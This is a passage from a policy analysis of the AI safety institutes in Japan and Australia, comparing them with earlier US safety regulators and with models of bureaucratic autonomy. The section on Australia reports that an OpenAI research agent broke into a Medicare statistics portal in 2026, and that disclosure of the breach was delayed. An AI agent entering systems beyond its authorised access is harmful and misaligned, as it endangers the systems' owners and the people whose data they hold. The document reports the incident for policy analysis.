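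Japan's AI safety institute has no statute of its own. The AI Promotion Act (2025) created an AI Strategy Headquarters, headed by the Prime Minister, and provided for a national AI plan. That plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025, is so far the clearest link between the headquarters and the institute. It called for the institute to roughly double its staff immediately and to carry out technical evaluations of AI models. This is strong political backing for an office without a statutory basis, though a later plan could withdraw it. The institute's findings reach the headquarters less directly, through the Cabinet Office and its council.

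Staffing grew slowly at first. The Japan AI Safety Institute had about 30 people in March 2026, including part-timers, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The report gives figures of about 200 for the British institute and about 60 each for the US center and the European AI Office. The figures for the other offices are Japanese estimates, so they deserve some caution. The American figure looks high for a budget of $10 million. The European figure is less than half the staff that the Commission planned in 2024, and might cover only those who work on safety.

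#### What shared ownership costs

The institute acknowledges that its structure has drawbacks. It calls itself a "virtual organization" whose partners have different rules and computer systems for handling information, and it says its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. Limits on civil servants' pay also make recruiting difficult. The institute notes that Britain brought policy and technical decisions together in one ministry.

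Slow decisions matter more when a task is urgent. A guide to data quality can wait a month for a committee, but a warning that a new model can break into power companies' networks needs a faster response. The police, the defense ministry and METI might each have a claim to handle that warning.

Shared ownership makes it hard for any one minister to turn the institute to his own purposes, but it probably also leaves none of them with much reason to fight for its budget. It also gives the institute regular contact with security officials and with ministries that regulate hospitals, farms and transport. The US center would have to build many of those relationships one at a time.

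The institute's definition of safety is broad too, and includes fairness and privacy, which the British and American offices have largely given up. Much of its output is practical help for businesses, such as guides to testing AI products, a handbook for chief AI officers and a free evaluation tool released in September 2025. It signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic that October. But in March 2026 it still described joint testing with private companies as something Japan needed to explore, although the British and American offices were already doing it.

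#### The business guidelines

In one documented case, the work of Japan's institute has entered government policy. METI and the communications ministry issue the AI Guidelines for Business, the government's main voluntary advice on managing AI. The institute and METI jointly run the secretariat of the expert group that updates the guidelines, and a new version came out in March 2026.

This is real influence, since a secretariat usually prepares the drafts that the experts discuss. It differs from the British institute's influence on Andy Burnham, though, because the Japanese institute was helping to write a document that the ministries already wanted. The guidelines also aren't binding. In a second, weaker case, a communications ministry subcommittee on AI security used the institute's catalogue of known attacks as reference material at its first meeting, but this doesn't show that the catalogue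 changed officials' minds.

### Australia: a branch that advises regulators

Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but didn't announce an institute until 25 November 2025. The Minister for Industry and Innovation, Tim Ayres, said in an interview that the institute would work in his department, "in the heart of government".

A week later, the government's National AI Plan dropped the mandatory guardrails the government had proposed for high-risk AI. Existing regulators would instead apply privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety laws to AI, with advice from the new institute. Experts were divided, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared relying on existing laws to regulating drones with road rules, because AI agents carry out tasks that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote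 those laws. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed the plan to look for gaps in existing law before writing new law. Her argument is reasonable, but it depends on somebody finding the gaps quickly, and the institute had not yet opened.

Australia's AI Safety Institute is a branch of the Technology and Digital Policy Division in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and has no statutory powers, according to internal briefings in the department's *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). It has four teams, which track new risks, test models, advise agencies, and manage relations with regulators. The last team also checks whether regulators act on the risks the institute identifies, but it can't make them act.

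The institute received A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, and will get A$7.9 million a year after that. At recent exchange rates, this is roughly half what the US center gets. If each employee cost A$200,000 a year, A$7.5 million would pay for about 37 people, with nothing left for computers.

The institute is some way from the heart of government that Ayres described. A general manager leads it, and the briefings to ministers went out under the division head's name. Its advice to companies and the public goes mainly through another body, the National AI Centre. This uses the center's existing contacts but makes it harder for the institute to become known.

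The department expected Australia's AI Safety Institute to start testing frontier models in-house by the end of April 2026. The institute now lists cooperation agreements with frontier developers, joint tests with other countries, and technical work with CSIRO (the national science agency) and the Australian Signals Directorate (the electronic intelligence agency).

### Nine days before anyone told the institute

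On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records. The company recorded the incident internally by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age, uses documents released in parliament to recount what happened next. Services Australia's security team confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Signals Directorate. On Saturday 19 September an aide to the minister for government services texted the agency's head of cybersecurity to ask whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute. He had not, and the aide suggested sending the institute some advice on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Kate Conroy, the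 institute's general manager, contacted him soon afterwards.

Services Australia had a decent reason to treat the problem first as an ordinary security hole. The institute also wasn't the only office left uninformed, since the Prime Minister's office heard nothing until that Saturday. Still, an AI agent had hacked the government, and the government's AI experts became involved largely because an aide expected an awkward question. An office that depends on other agencies to call it can be left out when they don't think of it.

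The breach changed government policy much more than anything the institute is known to have found. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for mandatory safety rules and a new regulator that could impose large penalties. Frontier developers would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluations. The institute would carry out these evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review led by the Prime Minister's department.

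There is no documented case of the institute's findings shaping either the review or the plan. It may well have advised on both, but the government has kept the full review secret.

The plan would make the institute much more important, because companies would have to allow testing of their models. It would also separate testing from enforcement, as British MPs proposed in the same month. But there was no draft bill when Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed the announcement. The government intends to legislate in 2027 and has not yet decided the thresholds or penalties. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the testers would come from, which is a fair question because the institute has A$7.5 million a year.

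The institute also competes for ministers' attention with a separate Office of AI. The government created that office in July 2026 to oversee the design of national AI standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). The November plan would put the mandatory rules into those standards, so the Office of AI could end up with more say over what companies must do than the institute, which tests the models.

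### The international network

All three countries belong to a network that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It first met in November 2024 on American initiative. The other members are the United States, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and Singapore. Britain now coordinates the network's work.

The members hold technical meetings and test models together. Their joint exercises have covered how well safety tests work in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or help with fraud. This work is useful for small offices because a Japanese team of 30, for instance, can check whether a model's safeguards hold in Japanese but would struggle to do so in Korean, French and Swahili. In February 2026 the network published a document on where its members agree and disagree about evaluation. They agreed, for example, that an evaluation should have a clear purpose,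 which suggests that some of the shared science is still basic.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US center had dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier, so the change probably made it easier for the Americans to stay. The joint testing continued under the new name, and the Japanese, Korean and Australian institutes kept "safety" in their names.

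Membership of the network may help most when a government is deciding whether to create an institute. Australia was a founding member a year before it announced an institute. When officials briefed ministers on the announcement, they presented the institute as a way to reaffirm Australia's international commitments and noted that the network would meet ten days later. A government that has signed declarations and sends people to meetings will find it a little embarrassing to have no institute. Comparisons with other members can also support a request for more staff, and Japan's institute made such a comparison in its annual report.

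There is less evidence that membership gives an existing office more power at home, and claims about the network's benefits come mostly from its members. The network can't give them money, legal powers or a meeting with a minister, and it can't guarantee access to models. Britain was coordinating the network in 2026 when the US government, another member, kept the newest American models from British testers.

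## Earlier safety offices inside departments that promoted an industry

Most AI safety offices sit in a ministry that also wants its country's AI companies to prosper, such as the commerce department in the United States or the industry department in Australia. The US government has tried similar arrangements for air travel, nuclear power and offshore oil. It put the people responsible for safety in bodies with other, often conflicting, jobs, and later moved them out. Congress made the move for aviation and nuclear power in 1974, and the Interior Department made it for offshore oil after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

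### Aviation: an investigator in the Transportation Department

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, decides their probable cause and recommends changes. It opened in 1967 as a formally independent five-member board inside the new Department of Transportation. The department handled only its personnel, budget and housekeeping, which Congress thought a large department could do more cheaply for an agency of fewer than 300 people. But the same law also put the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, into the department. If the Board blamed a crash on an air traffic controller, it was blaming its own department. The conflict therefore came more from the department's wish to avoid blame than from its promotion of airlines.

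The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974) describes how the FAA and the White House then tried to influence the Board. In October 1970 the FAA's two top officials asked to revise accident reports before the Board published them. They disliked an unreleased report that gave the FAA some responsibility for a 1969 midair collision that had killed more than 80 people. The Board refused. White House aides then pressed its chairman, John Reed, to remove the executive director, a career civil servant and a Democrat whose work Reed praised. A former aide to a Republican senator took over nearly all of the director's duties. He had no background in aviation safety, told the staff that the Board was not independent, and tried without success to change the definition of "probable cause".

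In March 1973 a Transportation Department official warned Reed that the administration might discipline Republican members if the Board's annual report again discussed its independence. Members remembered the message differently. William Haley understood that the Board should also stop criticizing the FAA in public, while Isabel Burgess said that nobody had used the word "discipline" to her. Reed said the official later told him to ignore the threat. The passage that prompted the warning said that the department had not infringed the Board's independence, but that the public tended to think it had.

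The committee had a Democratic chairman and reported seven weeks after Richard Nixon resigned, so it had some reason to emphasize scandal. It also printed letters in which several Board members denied that the department had influenced their accident findings. The pressure seems to have affected jobs and the annual report but not the Board's conclusions about crashes, so separation was mostly a precaution. The committee argued that the appearance of independence mattered as much as the reality, since few people would trust an investigator that looked like part of the agency it was investigating.

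Congress made the Board a separate agency in 1974. NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes the reasoning that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent". The Board now sends its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, which makes it harder to cut the budget quietly. It can't regulate anyone, and agencies can reject its recommendations. But it can examine wreckage, obtain flight recorders and impound evidence, and agencies have 90 days to answer its recommendations, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes the law.

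The Board can get results without the power to give orders, as it did after a seaplane dived into the water off Washington State in September 2022, killing all ten people on board. Investigators found that a missing lock ring had let a nut unscrew in flight in the mechanism that adjusts the tail. The Board's recommendations included clearer maintenance instructions, and the manufacturer rewrote its manual. In April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash, the Board marked three of these recommendations as satisfied, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

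FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives* reported in 2017 that recipients had acted favorably on more than 80% of the Board's 14,522 recommendations. In 2025 the Board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, a success rate of 88% across those two categories. These figures need some care because the Board grades the responses itself and doesn't count open recommendations as failures. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that some aviation recommendations had waited for years, and that agencies never adopted some critical ones even as more people died in accidents. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *Transportation safety board urges changes but can't require them*, the usual obstacles include cost, dislike of regulation and a lack of public pressure.

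The figures also can't show whether separation helped. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) starts in 1988, fourteen years after the act, and the rate stays between 80.5% and 82.5% until 2008. The rate varies so little that it is probably cumulative since 1967, which would mix the Board's years inside the department with its years outside. But the figures are decent evidence that an adviser with no regulatory power can get most of what it asks for, at least when it investigates real crashes and publishes its findings.

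### Nuclear power: the emergency cooling dispute

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a more direct conflict, because a 1954 law required it both to promote civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, Walker (2000) called these roles inseparable and incompatible. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors of up to 1,000 megawatts, although the industry had experience only with reactors of 200 megawatts or less. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%.

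The larger reactors made the public's protection depend much more on emergency cooling. Water carries heat away from a reactor's core. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but the radioactive material in the fuel still gives off enough heat to melt the core. An emergency cooling system has to flood the core with new water within about a minute. In the older, smaller reactors, engineers were confident that the containment building would hold even if the core melted. By 1967 an AEC task force had concluded that engineers could no longer safely assume this for the large ones.

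In late 1970 and early 1971, AEC researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a simulated core nine inches long, compared with about twelve feet for a real one. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break as the original coolant. The model was too crude to prove that a real system would fail, but the computer programs the AEC relied on to license reactors had not predicted this result. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, the AEC tried to keep the results quiet and withheld information even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

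The AEC then hurried out interim safety criteria in June 1971, despite a warning to the task force behind them. Morris Rosen, who led the branch that assessed how such systems would perform, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, had written to the task force on 1 June. They said the programs could not predict the systems' performance well enough to provide a clear basis for licensing.

*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, from the 1970s, describes what happened to the doubters. It sides with the AEC's critics but relies heavily on letters, memos and testimony from public hearings that began in January 1972. That month the AEC moved Rosen from his job to an advisory one, and Colmar asked for a transfer. At the hearings, a lawyer asked whether any task force member could not personally support the official testimony. Norman Lauben, who had worked under Rosen, reluctantly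 raised his hand. He explained that a 20% change in one variable, which was within the measurement error, could turn an acceptable cooling system into one that might not prevent a meltdown. The task force's chairman disagreed, then admitted that Lauben understood the subject better than he did.

Scientists at the AEC's laboratories had similar doubts. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, P. L. Rittenhouse had found that fuel rods swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the peak the criteria allowed. The AEC cancelled funding for these experiments in the same month it issued the criteria. When Rittenhouse testified that many colleagues shared his concerns, the lawyers asked him to prove it, and he read out 28 names.

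Much of this traces back to Milton Shaw, whose division developed new reactors and also controlled the research on reactor safety. The AEC's licensing staff worked in a separate branch from the developers, but they still needed Shaw's experiments to judge a design. From 1965 to 1968 the AEC diverted or failed to spend $12 million of its safety research money, or 8.5% of the total. Some of this paid for work on the breeder reactor, a design that makes more fuel than it uses and that the AEC badly wanted. J. Curtis Haire, the safety manager for a contractor in Idaho, testified that his laboratory had to remove nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Shaw agreed that this was censorship, in a sense, but said reports should contain facts and not speculation. Haire later lost his post and became head of program development, a move that was officially unrelated to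 his testimony.

The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, does not seem to have wanted this. In October 1971 he had told the industry that the agency would act as a referee and not fight the industry's battles, and he asked Oak Ridge's director to have his scientists testify without reservation. His good intentions did little to protect people two or three levels below him. The staff's memos had the most effect outside the agency. Lawyers for environmental groups obtained many of them by threatening to sue under the Freedom of Information Act and received others in unmarked envelopes.

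After 135 days of hearings, the AEC made small but important changes to the criteria in December 1973, a year before Congress split the agency. The staff's doubts therefore had an effect while they still worked for an agency that promoted nuclear power, but only through a public hearing, after raising them through the normal chain of command had failed.

### The new nuclear regulator

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), giving its promotional work to the Energy Research and Development Administration and its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Critics had long objected that the AEC regulated the same industry it promoted. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon also wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and, presumably, do it faster.

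The NRC did much the same licensing work as the AEC's regulatory staff, but it had final authority on safety. The law also gave it its own research office, so it no longer had to depend on someone like Shaw for research. In January 1979 the NRC showed some independence by withdrawing its full endorsement of the summary of a major study, begun under the AEC, that had found the risks of nuclear power to be very small.

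Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant through a valve stuck open, and about half of its core melted. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced it to a trickle. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on. The NRC, although a separate regulator, had missed a warning in its own industry's records. It then set up an office to review such records, tightened operator training and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site.

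Critics have accused the NRC of being captured, or coming to serve the industry it regulates. A House subcommittee said in 1987 that it had failed to keep the industry at arm's length, and Barack Obama called it a captive of the industry while running for president in 2007. It's hard to say how far this is true. The NRC's history describes new rules after Three Mile Island that cost the industry money, though government agencies tend to describe themselves favorably. The accusation is plausible because a regulator with only one industry to supervise hears mostly from that industry and needs its engineers. Separation ended the NRC's legal duty to promote nuclear power, but left it exposed to this pressure.

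### Offshore oil: safety and revenue under one director

According to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, given to Congress, the Secretary of the Interior issued an order creating the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982, after a commission found that the government was bad at collecting royalties (the share of oil and gas income that companies owe for drilling on public land). The MMS regulated the safety of companies' rigs, but it also leased them areas of seabed and collected what they owed, so more drilling brought the government more money.

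On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. The blowout killed 11 workers and released about four million barrels of oil, according to KUNC's *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched* (2011). A national commission concluded that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from the start, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The commission's co-chairman, Bob Graham, said that revenue had consistently come before safety.

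About six years earlier, a consultant had warned the MMS that the device meant to seal a well in a blowout might not work in deep water, but the MMS required no changes, according to the Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service’s dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010). The newspaper also reported that the MMS had suppressed its own scientists' warnings about drilling in the Arctic and had approved a BP spill plan that listed walruses among the animals of the Gulf of Mexico. The walrus error suggests that nobody had read the plan properly.

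The commission emphasized that second kind of failure. *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), a reprint of part of its report, explains that the rules did not require a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a sealed well will hold when the pressure above it drops. They also lacked detailed requirements for testing the cement that keeps a well stable. The Macondo crew ran a negative-pressure test but misread it, which contributed heavily to the blowout. Experts at the AEC had known about the danger and met resistance from their managers, whereas the MMS often lacked people who knew enough to object. The commission thought it unfair to blame the agency alone, since industry, Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support stricter rules and more funding.

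Interior Secretary Ken Salazar moved to break up the MMS about a month after the spill began, long before the commission reported in January 2011. He could act quickly because a secretary's order had created the agency. He first replaced it with a single bureau that had separate divisions for safety, leasing and revenue. Graham and his co-chairman, William Reilly, objected that the divisions still reported to the same senior official, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. By October 2011 the department had moved revenue collection to a separate office and split the rest into a leasing bureau and a safety bureau.

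The new arrangement gave safety its own director, though still under the Interior secretary. In 2016 the safety bureau tightened its rules on well control, including those for the devices that are supposed to stop blowouts, and in 2019, under a president who wanted more drilling, it relaxed several of them. That reversal is some evidence that the split had limited effect. The old structure may also have mattered less than it seemed to. The MMS's revenue staff mostly worked in Colorado, far from the inspectors on the Gulf coast, so it was mainly the director and his superiors who handled both jobs. If the pressure to drill came from elected politicians, it would reach a separate safety bureau as well. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, connects the decision to disband the MMS with public and political attitudes after the spill, which is consistent with the reform coming before the inquiry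 had finished.

### How far this applies to AI

All three separations followed a scandal or a disaster that also brought new rules, more public attention or both, so separation can't be credited with everything that improved afterward. There is better evidence of how promoters can damage safety work. In these cases they cut off experiments, edited reports and moved people to other jobs. The same could happen to an AI office in a department with no interest in promoting AI, if an official willing to interfere controlled its money and publications. Some of the pressure on the NTSB came from the White House, as did the 2026 order for the US center to stop publishing, and moving the center out of the Commerce Department would not have prevented that order.

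AI offices also have much less evidence to draw on than the NTSB does. FleetOwner put the NTSB's caseload at about 1,600 aviation accidents and incidents a year, and decades of that work have produced a long record of what makes planes crash. Serious incidents with AI agents have been public for only a few months, and the companies involved often decide how much to disclose. The engineering is less settled too. An investigator can find out whether a lock ring was missing, and everyone will agree that it should have been there, but nobody has a comparable list of what an AI model needs to be safe. A recommendation that takes three years to carry out is still useful for a seaplane, but by then most AI developers will have replaced the model that caused the problem.

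The AEC in 1971 is a closer match. It had no record of accidents in large reactors and little operating experience with reactors of the size it was approving, and its experts disagreed about whether small tests were much use for predicting how a real reactor would behave. AI testers face a similar difficulty when they try to predict the next model's behavior from experiments on the current one. But the AEC's scientists could heat a fuel rod until it burst and compare the temperature with an official limit, which AI testers rarely have.

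AI offices differ from these earlier agencies most in their legal powers. The AEC and the MMS could refuse permission to operate, and the NTSB can take a flight recorder without the airline's consent. Most AI offices can examine unreleased models only if developers agree. The US center's place in the Commerce Department exposes it to commercial pressure, but also gives it some leverage through the secretary's authority over export controls. If Congress made the center independent without giving it a right to see models, the center would lose that leverage and might get less access than it has now.

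## Can officials advance aims their political superiors do not openly support?

Officials in an AI safety office may want more caution about AI than their minister or president publicly supports. Whether they can achieve this depends largely on what that leader privately thinks. The leader may agree with them but be unable to say so, have no settled view, or be opposed. Outsiders often can't tell which, since a leader who never mentions AI safety could be in any of these positions.

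Discretion differs from autonomy in that a superior can easily take discretion back. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon note that formal models of government mostly treat the two as the same, while historical studies give more weight to an agency's reputation, its allies and its ability to change what politicians want. An office with those assets has some power that its superior did not grant and can't easily remove.

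### When the leader privately agrees

Suppose a technology minister thinks AI companies need firmer oversight, but her government is courting their investment. She can still help her officials by keeping good people in their jobs, defending their budget and asking few questions about how they interpret their mandate. If the companies complain, she can say the officials acted on their own.

This suits a politician who fears blame more than she wants credit. *The Risk Game and the Blame Game* (Hood 2002) examines how leaders hand risky decisions to other bodies in the hope of avoiding blame. Sometimes they are blamed anyway. After the privatization of water companies in England and Wales in 1989, voters seem to have blamed politicians for problems with the safety of drinking water. In a British poll in autumn 2000, 63% of respondents mostly blamed their own government for rising fuel prices,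 although oil exporters had limited production and world prices were going up. A minister who expects to be blamed anyway has less reason to let an AI office act on its own.

Hood also describes a dilemma for politicians choosing expert advisers. If they choose advisers from one school of thought, the advisers will probably agree, which makes it easier to blame them for a mistake. But other experts are then more likely to dispute the advice, and the politicians end up sharing the blame. An AI office would have this problem if it were made up only of people who expect AI to escape human control, or only of people who dismiss the idea.

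The main risk for the official is that the minister can later deny having supported her. EUROPP's *Principals, agents and passing the buck* (2021) describes software engineers who were hired to write code and then blamed for wrongdoing. A superior can assign blame afterwards even though the contract never mentioned it. An official who stretched her mandate with a minister's silent approval could easily be blamed in the same way. The support also ends when the minister leaves, and it may never have existed, because an official can easily mistake silence for consent.

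When political superiors privately agree with officials, it is also hard to tell whether the officials got their own way. In *State building through reputation building*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter took the closures of the smallest US post offices as evidence of the Post Office's independence, because they included offices run by Republican patrons. Samuel Kernell thought instead that Congress wanted the closures and used the Post Office to hide its support for them. If Kernell is right, the closures are not evidence of independence.

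This is the easiest situation to defend ethically, because the person who answers to voters knows what the office is doing and can stop it. But the voters don't know, so they can't hold her responsible for a policy she denies having. She is mostly to blame for that, though an official who misleads a parliamentary committee to protect her shares the blame.

### When the leader has no settled view

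Leaders have no firm opinion on most technical subjects, so the officials who write their briefings can influence the opinions they form. Andy Burnham is a plausible example, since he had said little about AI before he quoted the British institute's letter.

In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) use a mathematical model to explain why a legislature would knowingly let officials with their own aims shape policy. In the model, officials must give something up to become experts, such as years spent on a narrow subject. Some officials ("zealots") care about policy, while others ("slackers") care only about material rewards. The legislature can't see which type an official is, but it can see who has become an expert. It then decides how far that official may move policy away from the default.

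Slackers never find expertise worth the effort, but zealots do if they expect to keep their jobs and have enough discretion to move policy towards what they want. The legislature therefore ends up with either officials who know little and have no discretion, or experts who use some of their discretion for their own ends. It would prefer neutral experts who carry out its wishes, but nobody in the model has a reason to become one.

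The bargain fails when the subject involves little uncertainty, because expertise then has too little value to justify it. It may also fail when the officials' aims are very different from the legislature's. Frontier AI clearly involves enough uncertainty, so the model suggests that an AI office has decent prospects under a leader whose aims are fairly close to its own and poor prospects under one whose aims are quite different.

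In the model, officials will also give up more to become experts if they are more likely to keep their jobs. A government that makes officials easier to dismiss should therefore get fewer experts. This fits AI testing only partly, because a tester can take many of her skills to a company that pays more. But Gailmard and Patty's result holds as long as some of the expertise loses its value outside government, and knowing how to get a finding through a department probably does.

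80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, makes a similar case more plainly. It has recommended government work to people worried about catastrophic risks from AI. It reasons that governments will make important decisions about AI and few officials understand it well, so somebody who does can have unusual influence. This argument is plausible, but it isn't evidence that such people have changed policy. Political superiors can also read the advice, and some may suspect applicants who follow it of having an agenda.

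An undecided leader is equally open to people who want less testing. White House advisers who think testing slows deployment can brief a president too, and usually have better access than a unit inside NIST.

Advising a leader who hasn't made up her mind is part of an official's job. It becomes manipulation when officials show her only the findings that support their preferred conclusion, even if every finding is true. For example, a briefing on the Mythos test would have misled ministers if it had left out that the simulated network had no defenders.

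### When the leader is opposed

Carpenter's historical work offers the best case that officials can win against open opposition. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) defines autonomy as officials acting as they wish while politicians who would prefer something else defer to them. He thinks this autonomy comes from leverage rather than formal authority.

His first example is Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Agriculture Department. In 1905 Pinchot persuaded Congress to move the forest reserves from the Interior Department to his own, against the wishes of Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House. He had publicized his bureau's work heavily and assembled supporters who otherwise had little in common, including ranchers, women's clubs and the Sierra Club. He then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that Congress had never considered. In 1906 Harvey Wiley, the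 department's chief chemist, completed a twenty-year campaign for a national food and drug law with the backing of more than 100 organizations.

The Interior Department had more formal authority than either man. It managed vast public lands and distributed billions of dollars in veterans' pensions, but it mostly did what Congress wanted and then lost control of the forests. Carpenter concludes that an agency needs a reputation for doing something no one else can, and support from groups too varied to belong to any single party or interest.

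Pinchot's case is less encouraging for AI officials than it looks, because President Theodore Roosevelt, his ultimate superior, supported the transfer. The opponent Pinchot defeated was a hostile legislator. When he later publicly attacked President William Howard Taft's administration, Taft fired him. The Post Office is a better example of officials defying their superiors. After 1905, Roosevelt and congressional Republicans tried to turn its anti-vice powers against their political opponents, and postal officials refused. But refusing an improper order is easier than carrying out a new policy the president dislikes.

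The US center only partly meets Carpenter's conditions. It can draw on classified expertise that outside testers lack, and OpenAI, a Republican senator and the Federation of American Scientists have spoken up for it or its work. But companies and nonprofits also test models, and the center has had only three years to build a reputation like Wiley's.

### How leaders keep control

Leaders don't have to watch every decision an office makes. In 1987 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that politicians can write procedures that greatly reduce the need for this monitoring. An agency may have to announce its plans early, consult certain groups and justify its decisions with evidence. Those groups can complain before a policy is final, which gives politicians time to step in. If the politicians choose the groups well, the procedure also makes decisions more likely to favor the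 people they wanted to help. Lutnick's instruction that the US center should work with industry first probably has some of this effect, since companies can hear of the center's plans early and complain to him.

The evidence for this theory is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested it on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, pays to doctors. The agency in charge invited public comments on its plans and responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to the people the reform was supposed to benefit. The theory predicts the opposite. Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways, so the result doesn't show that the agency was free to do as it liked.

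Money and dismissal are cruder but more reliable tools. Gailmard's *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* models an official who can exceed her limits but faces a penalty for doing so, and a legislature that can pay to investigate the subject itself. Governments can apply this by making dismissal easier, which increases the penalty for disobedience, and by securing a second source of expertise, which makes the official less necessary. Trump's June 2026 order gave him such a source by putting the National Security Agency in charge of judging models' cyber capabilities.

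There is also a democratic objection to officials pursuing their own aims, even successfully, because voters can't remove a model tester as they can a president. If officials may act on their own convictions about AI, so may those who think the risks are exaggerated and would willingly suppress a warning. Managers at the Atomic Energy Commission did something close to this when they spent safety money on a reactor design they favored.

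One reply is that democratic authority comes from laws as well as from leaders' wishes. An official in the European AI Office who insists on applying the AI Act against her commissioner's wishes can point out that elected politicians passed it. Officials at the US center and the British institute mostly can't make this argument, because no statute gives either office its duties. Their superiors can redirect them very easily, which may give them more reason to resist, but their democratic case for resisting is weaker.

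### Why a leader stops listening

An office without power still has information, but that information helps only if the leader believes the office's reports. A small example can show when she should believe them.

Let w be how careful AI developers already are. It is +1 if they are very careful and −1 if they are careless, with an equal chance of each, and only the office knows which. The leader chooses x, the strictness of her policy. The overall level of caution is x + w. The leader wants this level to be 0 and the office wants it to be b, so b is how much more caution the office wants than she does. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual level and the one they wanted.

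With no advice, the leader's best choice is x = 0. The outcome is then +1 or −1, and she loses 1 either way. If the office tells her the truth, she can cancel out w, so the outcome and her loss are both 0. The table shows what the office loses if it tells the truth and if it lies and she believes it.

| What the office wants | Developers | Loss from telling the truth | Loss from a lie she believes |
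|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | Careful (w = +1) | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| b = 0.5 | Careless (w = −1) | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| b = 1.5 | Careful (w = +1) | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| b = 1.5 | Careless (w = −1) | 2.25 | 12.25 |

When b is 0.5, honesty is always in the office's interest, and the leader's loss falls from 1 to 0 even if the office doesn't share her aims exactly.

When b is 1.5, the office gains by calling careful developers careless, because she will then choose a strict policy and the outcome will be 2, close to what it wants. It therefore reports carelessness every time. The leader can work this out, so she learns nothing from its reports and goes back to x = 0. She ignores the true warnings along with the false ones. (The change happens at b = 1.)

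The office is also worse off when the leader ignores it, with an average loss of 3.25, compared with 2.25 if it could commit itself to honesty. Because it wants much more caution than she does, it has less influence over her.

Suspicion alone can do some of this damage. Suppose the office really has b = 0.5, but the leader thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it has b = 1.5. When it reports that developers are careless, she thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the report is true. Her best response is then x = 0.5 instead of 1, so a true warning from an honest office gets half the response it warrants. She would still fully believe a report that developers are careful, because only an office with moderate aims would send one.

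A safety office gains credibility from reassuring results. The British institute found that its testers now need hours instead of minutes to get round some models' safeguards, and that finding probably makes its warnings more persuasive.

The example assumes that the leader can't check a report, but she can often check the results of AI tests. If other testers can repeat a test, she doesn't have to trust the people who ran it first. Secret results are harder to check, so an office that can't publish has to rely more on its reputation for honesty. Once a leader believes that an office is pursuing its own aims, she stops listening to it, even when it is right.

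### What the AI cases can show

The US center kept doing safety work after the Commerce Department took "safety" out of its name. Officials may have been quietly pursuing an aim their superiors had dropped, but the evidence fits equally well with Lutnick privately wanting the work, or not caring much as long as the name changed. His published task list kept model testing, so the staff were mostly following instructions. Supporting the first explanation would require evidence of an order to stop that the staff evaded, and no such order is public. In Britain, Peter Kyle openly said that the work would stay the same, so the question barely arises.

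When American leaders ordered the center in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations, it obeyed. It kept testing, which nobody had told it to stop. This is only one case, but it suggests that officials can do a good deal within a loosely worded mandate and not much against a direct order.

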